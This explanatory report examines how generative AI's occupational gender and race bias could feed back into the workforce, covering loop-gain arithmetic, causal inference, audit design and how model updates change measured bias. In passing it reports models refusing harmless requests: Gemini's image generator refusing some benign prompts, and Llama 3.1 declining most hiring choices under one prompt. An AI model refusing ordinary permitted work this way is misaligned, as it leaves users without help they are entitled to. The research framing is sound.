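# Why occupational bias feedback loops are hard to detect and measure

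## The feedback loop and what it would take to show it exists

In an occupational bias feedback loop, generative AI models learn who does which job from existing text and images, produce output that influences who takes up those jobs, and later learn from the changed workforce. These models produce text or images in response to a written request, called a prompt. Employers use them to help screen candidates, and people see AI-generated pictures of workers in advertisements, on news sites and on social media. If that output shows an occupation as male, female, white or young, it could affect who applies, who gets the job and what students choose to study.

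Researchers have measured several parts of this process separately, but nobody has yet observed all of it. The outcome to measure is occupational composition, the share of an occupation's workers who belong to a given group. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the official figures from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly household survey. Finding that an occupation and a model are both skewed is consistent with a loop, but also with several simpler explanations.

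### The loop traced through one occupation

Financial managers make a convenient example, because researchers have data on more than one stage. The full circuit would run as follows:

1. A certain mix of people works as financial managers.
2. Firms, journalists and the managers themselves publish text and pictures about the job.
3. AI developers collect some of this material into a training corpus.
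4. The developers train a model on the corpus and then adjust its behavior.
5. The model produces descriptions and images of financial managers.
6. Recruiters, applicants and students meet that output, and some of them decide differently.
7. Enough changed decisions alter the mix of people in the job, and the next corpus contains text and pictures of the new mix.

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) examined the steps from corpus to output in *How Far Can Bias Go?* They counted gendered words near job titles in Dolma, an open training corpus, and scored groups of occupations from 0 for an even gender split to 0.5 when one gender took every mention. Management occupations, which include financial managers in US statistics, leaned male and scored 0.30 in the corpus. They scored 0.35 in text from OLMo 7B, a language model trained on Dolma, and 0.05 in text from a version of OLMo 7B further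 trained to follow instructions.

The best-known experiment on the part of the loop where model output influences people is by Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. In the United States, men of all races hold only 44.3% of these jobs. Participants picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups. They chose the white man 32.36% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38.20% afterwards.

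The experiment ended there. Picking a face on a screen is some distance from hiring a manager, and a later model could respond only if many such choices changed who holds the job and the change then reached the material that developers collect. (Generated images can also enter a corpus directly, with no change in the workforce at all.)

### Four claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of the subject often pass quickly from one claim to another. The introduction to *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (2026), for instance, warns that models "might reproduce and even amplify" gender stereotypes and biases in the labor market. Reproducing a pattern, amplifying it and having an effect on the labor market are different things, and a study can establish one without the others. It helps to set out four claims:

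- Model output matches labor statistics.
- Model output exaggerates labor statistics.
- Model output changes people's decisions.
- The changed workforce alters later models.

A model can both match and exaggerate workforce demographics if matching refers to the ranking of occupations and exaggerating to the size of the gaps between them. It may rank nurses, teachers and carpenters correctly by share of women and still make nearly every carpenter a man. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), an audit of race and gender in AI-generated personas across 41 occupations, uses exaggeration in this sense, for cases where models amplify existing demographic skews. The images of financial managers do not fit that description, at least for gender, because women hold most of these jobs in the United States. The images overstated a stereotype that the workforce figures do not support.

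Showing that a model's output changes decisions requires evidence from people, which an audit of the model can't supply. Showing an effect on later models requires evidence from the data used to train them. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) includes reuse of data in its definition: where a decision affects an outcome, a loop forms only if someone uses the observed outcome again, for example as training data. Some loops close quickly inside one organization. One of the paper's examples is a hiring algorithm trained only on the candidates its employer has hired. The occupational loop is much longer because it has to pass through a labor market and then through whatever people publish about it.

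Researchers can describe a result as a feedback loop without having checked the return path. In another of their experiments, Glickman and Sharot asked 50 people to judge whether arrays of faces looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were sadder, but the participants called 53% of all the arrays sad. An image classifier trained on their answers labeled 65% sad. New participants who worked alongside the classifier started at about 50% and reached 61% in the last block of trials. Glickman and Sharot describe this as a feedback loop, and it is good evidence that bias can pass from people to a model and on to other people. In this report's terms it is a chain, and closing the loop would require training another model on the second group's answers.

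The closed loop that the warnings describe requires all four claims to be true. A feedback loop in the mathematical sense requires slightly less, because output that follows the workforce without exaggerating it would still respond to a change in the workforce. But the output does have to respond, and much of the available evidence doesn't show that it does.

### A steady push is not a loop

Suppose an image model shows financial managers as white men 85% of the time, whatever the real workforce looks like. Suppose also that its images influence employers, and the share of women in the job falls from about 56% to 54%. This would be a real and possibly serious effect of AI on the labor market, but it would not be a feedback loop, because the fall would not make the model's output any more skewed.

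A feedback loop requires the model's output to respond to the change it caused. The next model would have to learn from a world with 54% women, show fewer women than it otherwise would have, and so cause a further fall in women's share. *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red* (Roe, 2009), a review of feedback analysis for earth scientists, defines a feedback as a process that makes the forcing on a system "a function of the response", which a constant forcing is not. Water vapor is one example of a feedback, because warming puts more of it into the air, where it traps more heat.

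Regular retraining does not show that a feedback loop exists either. Pagan and colleagues consider a model that developers keep updating with new data that would have arrived whatever the model had decided. They class it as an open-loop system with memory. The model and the world both change over time, but the model's decisions do not affect what it learns next.

A long trend in workforce composition is therefore weaker evidence of feedback than it looks. People stay in jobs for years, so a constant push could move the workforce slowly for a decade without any feedback. A change in model output is also weaker evidence than it looks, because training alone can cause one. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed a later model, OLMo 3, through post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions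 and behave as they want. When the prompt left gender open, the odds that the model wrote about a woman were about three times as high at the end of post-training as at the start, although the workforce had not changed. A shift of a few percentage points in who does a job may barely show in output that changes this much because of a developer's own training.

### Loop gain

A loop either exists or doesn't, but how much it matters depends on the loop gain, g, which is the fraction of an initial change in composition that returns as a further change after one trip round the loop.

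Take an initial fall of 2 percentage points in the share of women. The first trip adds 2g points, the second adds 2g², the third 2g³, and so on. When g lies between 0 and 1 the additions shrink, and the total is the initial change multiplied by

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g).

| Loop gain g | Multiplier 1/(1 − g) | Final fall from an initial 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (push only) | 1 | 2.0 |
| 0.05 | about 1.05 | 2.1 |
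| 0.5 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20.0 |

A loop with g = 0.05 adds a tenth of a point to the original change, while one with g = 0.5 doubles it. Proving that g is above zero therefore shows that a loop exists, but not that it is large enough to worry about. Estimating g for actual occupations requires evidence about every link in the loop.

The formula has some less obvious consequences. The multiplier rises slowly at first and then steeply, so an error of 0.1 in g makes little difference near zero and a great deal near 1. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit and the change grows until some other process stops it. Roe calls it a misconception that positive feedback automatically means runaway growth; for any g below 1 the system settles. Separate loops also reinforce each other. In Roe's arithmetic, one feedback that would multiply a change by 1.5 on its own and another that would multiply it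 by 2 have gains of 1/3 and 1/2. Together they multiply it by 6. An occupation could have one loop through hiring and another through students' choice of course, and studying each separately would understate their joint effect. (Roe's own vocabulary differs: he calls g the "feedback factor" and uses "gain" for the whole multiplier.)

The gain can also be negative. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes self-fulfilling loops from self-negating ones, in which people react in ways that prevent the predicted outcome. For example, a bank would dampen the change if it noticed that its generated recruitment images had become more male and responded by advertising to women.

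Machine learning theory has a similar result. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys research on predictions that alter what they predict. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can shift when the model changes; at ε = 0 the data do not depend on the model, so there is no loop. Repeated retraining converges on one stable model if ε is smaller than γ/β, where γ describes how sharply the training objective curves around its best solution and β describes how strongly changes in the data alter the objective's slope. Each retraining then leaves at most a fraction εβ/γ of the remaining distance to the stable model, a ratio that behaves much like g. The theorem assumes a simpler training objective than large generative models have, so it helps explain the logic of the loop but does not forecast how those models will behave.

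It does give a reason for caution about the first of the four claims. At the stable point, the model fits the data that its own use has produced, so those data give no reason to doubt it. If an occupational loop had already settled, a model whose output matched labor statistics perfectly might be accurate because the workforce had shifted toward that output.

### What would count as causal evidence

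Roe points out that the size of a feedback can be measured only against a defined reference system, which is the same system without the feedback. For financial managers, the reference would be a world in which the initial change in the workforce happened but later models kept learning from the old corpus. Nobody can observe that world, so researchers use causal inference to find a substitute for it.

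The main obstacle is the confounder, a cause that affects both exposure to AI and occupational composition. Suppose large banks adopt AI recruitment tools sooner than small ones and, in the same years, close branches whose managers are mostly women. The share of women would then fall fastest where AI use was highest, even if the tools had no effect. Bank size is the confounder. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that data may shift for many reasons, and that their theory deals only with shifts that the model causes. A theorist can exclude other shifts by assumption, but someone working with labor statistics has to show that the data meet the conditions for separating the causal effect from other explanations. These are called identification conditions.

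One way to meet them is to use a comparison group of people, firms or places that shows what would have happened without the exposure. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, a separate group did the same task but looked at fractals, which are abstract geometric patterns, instead of generated managers. They chose the white man 28.42% of the time before seeing the fractals and 27.28% after. The two groups started at different levels, so comparing only their final answers would mislead. Difference-in-differences compares the changes instead. The exposed group's rate rose by 5.84 points and the comparison group's fell by 1.14, so the estimated effect is about 7 points. The method works if both groups would have moved in parallel without the exposure, which is plausible over one laboratory session but much harder to defend for banks over ten years.

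Researchers cannot assign AI models to whole labor markets, so they look for natural experiments, events outside their control that expose some groups and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. A regulator that suspended a chatbot in one country over a privacy dispute might create one. The economist Joshua Angrist's paper on peer effects, the influence of schoolmates on each other, shows why such designs matter. Ordinary regressions find a strong association between students' achievement and that of their peers. The strongest evidence comes from designs that vary the peers for reasons unrelated to achievement, and in Angrist's reading these have found few socially significant effects. Strong associations between AI use and occupational composition could shrink in the same way.

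A well-designed study may still miss a true effect if its sample is too small. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect a study would find with a given probability, called its statistical power and usually set at 80%. In the experiment with financial managers, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups ran from 1 to 13 points. By a rough calculation from that interval, a study this precise would have a minimum detectable effect of about 8 or 9 points. A null result from such a study would be only weak evidence against an effect of one or two points, though a change of that size would be large in a national workforce.

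Most measurements so far concern gender, but loops involving race or age would raise the same problems. Confounding may be worse for age, because if fewer people in their twenties enter an occupation, the cause could be either that AI output portrayed it as a job for older people or that employers gave beginners' tasks to AI. For race, household surveys include few respondents from a group that makes up a small part of an occupation, which reduces statistical power further.

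## Measuring the occupational bias in model output

Output bias is the supposed cause in an occupational feedback loop. It is the gap between how a model portrays or treats a group in an occupation and a stated benchmark. For example, the bias in women's share of an occupation is their share in the model's output minus their share in the benchmark. Researchers measure output bias with audits, controlled tests in which they typically change only a person's gender, race or age and compare the model's outputs. The auditor chooses the task, the wording of the prompt, the benchmark and the official occupational category from which the benchmark figure is taken. Any of these choices can change the size of the measured bias, and most can reverse its sign.

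### The choice of task

An audit can ask a model to portray a worker, suggest a job, choose between candidates, advise on pay or write a resume, and the bias it finds can depend greatly on which answer the auditor records. *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* tested GPT-5 on 24 invented profiles of young Italian graduates, three times each, asking for a job, an industry and three adjectives. The jobs and industries did not differ significantly between women and men (p = 0.27 and p = 0.38), but the adjectives did (p = 0.002). Relational and emotional words appeared 27 times for women and 11 times for men, while leadership words appeared 13 times for women and 25 times for men. The study is too small to rule out a moderate difference in jobs, and the p-values are only rough guides because repeated answers about the same profile are not really independent.

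Models can also give different results when they compare candidates than when they rate them separately. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) describes an audit in which models more often chose the resume with a female name when they saw a man's and a woman's side by side, but scored men and women more equally when they rated resumes one at a time. In Rozado's own experiment, most models chose women slightly more often for promotions, university places and loans, and chose men and women about equally for layoffs and evictions.

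Two large audits disagree about whether there is a gender gap in the pay that models suggest. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) reports that all four models it tested recommended salary targets 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations higher for candidates with male names. Khern-am-nuai (2025) asked eight models to set hourly rates for 60,000 real freelancer profiles and found no evidence of gender discrimination, though the rates differed by up to 46% with age and by more than that with location. Both results may be right, because advising someone on a salary target is a different task from pricing a freelancer's work, and the audits tested different models.

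Systems already in use can have much smaller gaps than laboratory prompts suggest. In *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Kuhn (2025) created identical male and female profiles on China's four largest job boards. The jobs the boards recommended to women paid 0.2% less. These were conventional recommender systems, not generative models, but the result is a reason not to assume that a large gap in a forced choice means a large gap in practice.

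### Five possible benchmarks

Suppose a model's output shows women in an occupation 35% of the time. The figures below are invented, but they differ in ways that could easily arise in an occupation women have begun to enter.

| Benchmark | Women's share | Measured bias, in points | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current workforce | 30% | +5 | Does the output match who does the job now? |
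| New entrants | 45% | −10 | Does it match who is joining? |
| Applicants | 40% | −5 | Does it match who wants the job? |
| Parity | 50% | −15 | Does it treat women and men alike in number? |
| Public belief | 20% | +15 | Does it match what people already assume? |

None of these benchmarks is correct for every purpose. For a study of the feedback loop, the useful one is whatever would have guided the decision without the model. In screening, that is often closer to the applicant pool than to the workforce. If women made up 30% of the current workforce but 40% of equally qualified applicants, a tool whose shortlist was 30% women would slow women's entry, yet an audit against labor statistics would show no bias.

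For images, public belief may be the more relevant baseline. A picture can change a viewer's mind only if it differs from what the viewer expected, so images that are more male than the workforce could still make people's beliefs less male if they expected an even larger share of men. Parity is the natural standard when an audit presents two equally qualified candidates, but it describes most occupations poorly. A model that portrayed half of carpenters as women would meet that standard but badly misrepresent who does carpentry.

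### Which occupation is a "cleaner"?

An auditor who uses the workforce as the benchmark still has to decide which occupation's workforce to use, because people write prompts in everyday words and governments publish statistics under official codes. The US Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) has one code for janitors and cleaners and another for maids and housekeeping cleaners. Assuming women make up about 29% of janitors and about 89% of maids, the choice of code changes the benchmark by about 60 percentage points.

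Suppose that an image model, asked for "a cleaner", shows a woman 60% of the time. This overstates women's share by 31 points compared with janitors and understates it by 29 points compared with maids. Combining the codes doesn't give a single answer either, because the combined share depends on how many people work in each. For the same pictures, equal numbers would give a combined share of 59% and almost no bias, while two janitors for every maid would give a share of 49% and a bias of 11 points.

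A more specific prompt, such as "a hotel housekeeper", is less ambiguous, but it changes the test, because ordinary users may well type "cleaner". It is safer to keep the everyday word and report the result under each plausible occupation code.

In large audits, a computer usually has to match jobs to occupation codes. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) had 332,044 Indian job advertisements without codes. They used a language-processing model to turn each advertisement, and each official description of an occupation, into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. They gave each advertisement the code whose list pointed in the most similar direction. This makes it feasible to code so many advertisements, but an advertisement for a cleaner could get one code or another because of a few words about hotels or offices.

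The jobs were in India but were classified with US occupation codes, so benchmarks taken from US statistics may not fit them. Few advertisements stated a preferred gender. Among those that did, the preference was more often for men than for women in building and grounds cleaning and maintenance, a broad group that includes both janitors and maids, so a benchmark of 89% female would make little sense for these jobs.

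### Six models and the same job advertisements

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi gave each advertisement to six open models and asked which of two equally qualified candidates, Mr. X or Ms. X, should get an interview. The models had seven to nine billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. The female callback rate is the share of a model's clear choices that went to Ms. X, so parity is 50%.

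| Model | Female callback rate | Rate with "Mr." and "Ms." in reverse order | Average of the two | Segregation index at parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% | 50.6% | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18.4% | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 0.25 |
| Granite 3.1 | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70.5% | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86.4% | 0.32 |
| Gemma 2 | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93.3% | 0.38 |

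Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi conclude that most models tend to favor men, particularly for better-paid jobs. In their main test, however, three of the six models chose women more than half the time. Qwen chose women for about one advertisement in six and Gemma for almost seven in eight, so an employer who replaced Qwen with Gemma would have a tool that chose women far more often.

Reversing the two titles raised Ministral's female callback rate from 1.4% to 99.9%. Its result depended almost entirely on word order, so it should not count as a strong preference for men. The averages in the table are calculated from the two published rates, but an employer would get whichever extreme its own prompt produced, rather than the average.

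Llama 3.1 was the most stable model when the order changed, but it was sensitive to other changes in the prompt. Its female callback rate fell to 11% when researchers prompted it to act as a disagreeable person and rose to 95% when they prompted it to be open to experience. With the disagreeable prompt, it also refused to choose in 64% of cases, often on the grounds that choosing by gender would be discriminatory. A percentage based only on its clear answers therefore excludes most of its responses to that prompt.

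The last column of the table concerns differences between occupations. The segregation index, which economists call the dissimilarity index, is

D = ½ Σ | Fₒ/F − Mₒ/M |,

where Fₒ and Mₒ are the numbers of advertisements in occupation o for which the model chose a woman or a man, and F and M are the totals. It is 0 if women's and men's callbacks are spread across occupations in the same way and 1 if they never overlap. For example, take 100 advertisements for carpenters and 100 for care workers, and a model that chooses women for 20 of the first and 80 of the second. Its overall female callback rate is exactly 50%, but D is 0.6: 60% of the women's callbacks would have to move to the other occupation to match the men's.

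To compare the models fairly, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used the probability that each model attached to its choice. They adjusted the cutoff for that probability until every model chose women for half of the advertisements. The average bias, measured against parity, was then zero for all six models, but the index still ranged from 0.21 to 0.38.

In its unadjusted choices, Llama 3.1 chose women for 31% of construction and extraction jobs, 36% of production jobs and 50% of personal care and service jobs. Across the 23 broad SOC groups, these rates correlated at 0.84 with the share of advertisements that explicitly asked for women. The correlation was only 0.48 across detailed occupations, so the apparent strength of the stereotype depended on how finely the researchers coded the jobs. This sorting by gender remained after the researchers removed every advertisement that stated a preferred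 gender. The other models also showed positive correlations.

Changing the cutoff could even reverse a wage gap. Before the adjustment, the jobs for which Ministral chose women advertised wages about 22% higher than those for which it chose men. After the adjustment, the jobs for which it chose women advertised less than half as much as those for which it chose men. The first comparison reflected a small and unusual set of jobs because Ministral had originally chosen very few women, mostly where the employer asked for one.

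The test is artificial because recruiters normally compare resumes and would not ask a model to choose between two titles. It is good evidence that these models associate occupations with gender, but much weaker evidence about the shortlists an employer would get from them.

### Resumes, pay and screening in 98 occupations

An audit published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2026 covered more of the application process. The Peruvian newspaper El Comercio reported that the Italian and French researchers tested models on writing resumes, recommending pay and screening candidates in 98 occupations, from senior managers to carpenters. This let them compare the output for each occupation with real labor market patterns.

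In the baseline experiment, six models generated 35,280 resumes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), a blog post that draws on an account from Bocconi University. If the researchers divided the resumes evenly across models and occupations, each model wrote 60 per occupation, a modest number for judging how one model treats one job.

Resumes for women contained about 31% more terms about language skills and 10% more about an agreeable personality than those for men. They also contained about 5% fewer terms associated with ambitious positions. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the intended gender with 81% accuracy. Deleting a name may therefore leave a screening model with many other clues to the applicant's gender, particularly if the same kind of model wrote the resume.

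In screening, the models gave women lower scores in male-dominated occupations and higher scores in female-dominated ones. Bot Mutiny reports that the average gap across the whole sample was near zero. Pay recommendations followed real gender gaps by occupation when the application stated the person's gender. The pattern was weaker when only a name indicated gender, and it varied between models. However, *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* found a gap in favor of men with names alone in every model it tested.

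Elass (2024), in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, registered a plan for a project with a similar design, probably an earlier stage of the same one. The plan was to generate and screen about 45,000 resumes, including some for which the model received no information about gender. An early summary on Elass's curriculum vitae states that leading models "discriminate against women". If the two are the same project, the early results showed a general penalty for women, while the later results showed a pattern that changes direction between occupations.

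### What the disagreement means for the workforce

Other audits add to the disagreement over the average. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports a large randomized experiment in which leading models favored female candidates and disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. An average for gender alone would miss the disadvantage to Black men. By contrast, Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* reports that when ChatGPT wrote resumes itself, it made candidates with female names 1.6 years younger on average and then ranked them as less qualified.

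If screening output affects hiring, these results suggest that wide use of a model like Gemma would tend to raise women's share of interviewees, and wide use of one like Qwen would tend to lower it. The net effect on an occupation would depend on which models its employers used and how they worded their prompts. It can also depend on how developers train the models. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) examined hiring decisions by 29 models in 177 occupations and found that training models to behave as intended increased the effect of gender on those decisions.

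It is easier to see what the audits agree on if the bias in an occupation has two parts:

bias = a + k × (women's share of the occupation − 50%).

Here a is the model's general tilt toward women or men, and k is how strongly it sorts them into different occupations. The audits' results differ on a but are more consistent on k, at least for hiring choices. All six models in the Indian audit tended to choose women more often where employers asked for them, and the PNAS audit found a pattern in the same direction using the gender makeup of real occupations.

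Sorting can change the workforce even when a is zero. Suppose k is 0.1 and two occupations of equal size have 10% and 90% women. The bias is −4 points in the first and +4 in the second. If hiring followed this bias, women's share of all jobs would stay the same, but each occupation would become more dominated by its majority sex. A researcher looking only at women's total employment would find no effect.

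The distinction also matters for the loop, because a fixed tilt is a constant bias, whereas a positive k suggests that output responds to an occupation's composition. However, both audits measured k by comparing different occupations at one time, so they can't show whether later models would portray carpenters differently after a real change in who does carpentry. A model could have learned that carpenters are men and care workers are women from text that is decades old. To test for a response to change, researchers would have to repeat the same audit on successive models, with the task, prompt, benchmark and occupation codes held fixed.

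## How developers' changes to models alter what is being measured

Suppose a researcher compares employers that began screening applicants with ChatGPT in 2023 to employers that never did, and follows both groups until 2026. The researcher would record one treatment, "uses ChatGPT". But OpenAI replaced the model behind that name several times in those years, and each new model could treat women and men differently than the previous one did. The treatment could therefore change even if every employer kept using ChatGPT in the same way.

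*Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) calls this a compound treatment, because one label covers several more specific versions. *Causal inference with multiple versions of treatment and application to personalized medicine* (2020) explains that comparing treated and untreated groups, while controlling for confounders, can still estimate the overall effect of the current mix of versions. Estimating the effect of one version is harder, because the researcher must also account for whatever led people to use that version. Firm size would again be a confounder if large firms upgraded first. An overall effect for 2023 to 2026 applies to the models in use then, so it may not predict the effect in 2027 well.

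### Where developers can change the output

Filtering the training data can alter occupational bias even when the filter is unrelated to jobs. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image model. OpenAI trained one on its full dataset and the other on the same data without images that classifiers had marked as violent or sexual. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on the full dataset produced more men than women, while the one trained on filtered data produced almost only men. The filters had cut the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in more sexualized contexts and that the classifiers might be biased too.

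OpenAI largely corrected this by reweighting the training images. An image four times as likely to come from the unfiltered data as from the filtered data counted four times in training. With these weights, the changes in the two words' frequency shrank to about 1%, an increase for one word and a decrease for the other.

Post-training can reduce or increase bias, depending on the task. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), by OpenAI researchers, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred answers. Another language model rated harmful gender stereotyping as much lower in the final versions. In Wang, Shen and Thaler's hiring audit, by contrast, post-training strengthened the effect of gender.

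Developers can also change the output without retraining the model. They can do this through the system prompt, a set of instructions added to each conversation, usually out of the user's sight. In 2023 OpenAI connected its image model DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT, which rewrote users' requests before passing them on. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), people in the images from an early trial tended to be white, young and female, so OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions to make the rewritten prompts describe more diverse people. The pictures produced for "a portrait of a veterinarian" would then depend on those added descriptions.

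OpenAI also tried adding a second rewriting step. The best configuration scored 77.1 on OpenAI's internal test of desired behavior, while the released one scored 64.0. OpenAI chose the released configuration partly because it was faster, so the variety of people in the images depended in part on speed.

OpenAI notes that DALL·E 3 could give different results in ChatGPT than through the API, the interface that programmers use. Researchers often audit models by collecting thousands of outputs through an API, so they may be measuring outputs unlike those ordinary users saw.

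Output filters act after the model has produced an image or answer. Suppose a model generates equal numbers of images of women and men, and a filter blocks 10% of the images of women and 2% of the images of men. Women would then make up just under 48% of the images that reach users. Refusals can have a similar effect in text. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) asked ten models whether it was acceptable to harm a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Claude Fable 5 refused 16 of 50 questions about abusing a woman and none about abusing a man. The questions weren't about jobs, but the results show that refusals can depend on gender.

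### Two dated changes to image generators

On July 18, 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a new technique that applied when a prompt described a person without giving race or gender, as in "firefighter". In the company's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

The announcement gave a date for the change but no useful measure of its size. It did not report the share of women among the firefighters before or after, or describe how the technique worked. A press report in the AI Incident Database mentions that some images contained text users had not requested, which would fit a system that added words to prompts. Measuring the change now would require images saved from before it.

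Google made a more drastic change in February 2024. On February 23, three weeks after launching image generation in its Gemini app, it announced that it had suspended images of people. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, described two faults. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

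Google began restoring images of people to Gemini in August 2024, with a new model called Imagen 3. Google's *New in Gemini* announced early access for Gemini Advanced, Business and Enterprise users, starting in English. Within a single year, "Gemini use" could therefore mean seeing deliberately varied images of people, no images of people, or images from a different model.

These interventions also affect the loop gain. OpenAI's stated aim in 2022 was to reflect the diversity of the world's population, which does not change when more women become firefighters. If a fixed target like this determines a fraction λ of the gender balance in a model's output, and the training data determines the rest, the output responds only 1 − λ times as strongly to a change in the workforce, and the loop gain falls in the same proportion. With λ = 0.5, a gain of 0.5 becomes 0.25 and the multiplier drops from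 2 to about 1.33. With λ = 1, the output still has a constant influence on the workforce but no longer responds to it, so there is no feedback. An estimate of the gain made before an intervention would not hold after it.

### OLMo 3 after each stage of training

Outside researchers can rarely see how a commercial model changed during training, but they can for OLMo 3, because the Allen Institute for AI published its training data and a saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) from each training stage. In an October 2026 study, Gadhia and colleagues compared four checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter version. They prompted each checkpoint to write stories about people in 15 occupations, with and without a university education. For 9,600 of the stories, the prompt didn't specify gender, and the researchers used another language model to identify the character's gender.

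| Checkpoint | What the latest stage trained on | Odds of a woman, relative to base | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A large general corpus | 1 | |
| SFT | Example answers to imitate | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| DPO | Pairs of preferred and rejected answers | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 |
| RLVR | Tasks that a program can check | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 |

The odds are the chance that the story is about a woman divided by the chance that it is about a man. If the base model wrote about women in 20% of its stories about an occupation, an odds ratio of 3.14 would raise that share to 44%. A share of 50% would rise to 76%.

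The intervals for the three later checkpoints overlap heavily, so the evidence for a shift from the base model is much stronger than the evidence for a further rise at each stage. Part of the initial shift may come from the prompts, because the base model had to continue a first-person text while the later checkpoints received an instruction.

Gadhia and colleagues looked for an explanation in the data used for the first post-training stage, about 2.1 million pairs of instructions and responses. Female words such as "she" and "mother" occurred 7.7% more often than male ones, a difference far too small to explain odds that more than doubled. Most mentions of the 15 occupations leaned male. Even a researcher with the whole dataset would not have predicted the size of the change from counts of gendered words, and would have expected the opposite direction from counts of occupational mentions.

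Post-training increased the model's general tilt toward women, but its stories were still least likely to be about women when the occupation was male-dominated. In most other occupations, the model already wrote about women more often than their share of the US workforce would suggest, and post-training widened that gap. The study covers one fairly small model, so other developers' training may have different effects.

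### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

Successive image models don't show a steady trend either. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, September 2026) compared four generations of Stable Diffusion. Each model generated 20 images for every combination of 20 occupations and five prompt wordings, for a total of 8,000 images.

| Version | Male share of images | Women's share minus workforce share, in points | Average distance from an even split, in points |
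|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 77.0% | −27.1 | 28.9 |
| SD 2.1 | 77.3% | −27.6 | 31.5 |
| SDXL | 81.0% | −31.2 | 32.5 |
| SD 3 Medium | 70.1% | −20.4 | 29.1 |

The male share barely differed between the first two versions, rose with SDXL and then fell to its lowest level in SD 3 Medium. But the average occupation was no closer to an even split in SD 3 Medium than in SD 1.5, because the male share changed in different directions across occupations. Teachers and social workers were mostly men in the three earlier versions but 45% male in SD 3 Medium. Pilots were 80% to 88% male in the earlier versions and 98% male in SD 3 Medium. Replacing an earlier version with SD 3 Medium would therefore change the treatment in opposite directions for teachers and pilots.

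Software classified the gender of the people in the images, and one author checked 50 images and agreed with the software on 48. The researchers also used default settings, which many users change. These weaknesses matter most for small differences, such as the one between SD 1.5 and SDXL, and are unlikely to explain a fall of 30 points or more for teachers and social workers.

Older models can remain in use after new ones are released. SDXL had the highest male share of the four models, yet it is among the most widely adopted versions of Stable Diffusion. Gupta and Brown call this a deployment gap. A study that assumed people switched to each new model on its release would misclassify many people's exposure.

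### How opposite effects can average to zero

Suppose that without AI, women would make up 40% of hires at a group of employers. The employers use version A of a screening model for two years, then version B for two years, and make 1,000 hires with each.

| Years | Version | Women hired without the model | Women hired with it | Effect on women's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | A | 400 of 1,000 | 370 of 1,000 | −3 points |
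| 2025–26 | B | 400 of 1,000 | 430 of 1,000 | +3 points |
| All four | A and B | 800 of 2,000 | 800 of 2,000 | 0 |

A study of all four years would find that adoption had no effect, although each version changed the outcome of at least 30 hires. A larger sample would only make the estimate of zero more precise.

The average effect is the sum of each version's effect multiplied by its share of the hires. If the employers had made 3,000 hires with version B, the same two versions would have given an average of +1.5 points.

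*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested thirteen models on resume screening and found that they did not all favor the same gender. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 percentage points, while DeepSeek-V3.1 favored women by 2.12. If employers used these two models equally, the average bias would be 0.1 points in favor of women. Ten of the other twelve models significantly favored women, so an employer that upgraded from GPT-3.5-turbo would probably have reversed the direction of its bias.

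Biases can also fade. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) reports weaker gender and racial biases in later models than in early ones, so averaging over the whole period would understate the early effect and overstate the current one.

### Keeping a record of the treatment

The simplest remedy is to save outputs while a model is still available. An archive should contain the exact prompt, the answer or refusal, the date, the product and any version information the developer discloses. Some developers disclose very little about the version. When Bolzoni and Capraro tested Microsoft Copilot in May 2026, for example, it identified its model only as a member of the GPT-5 family.

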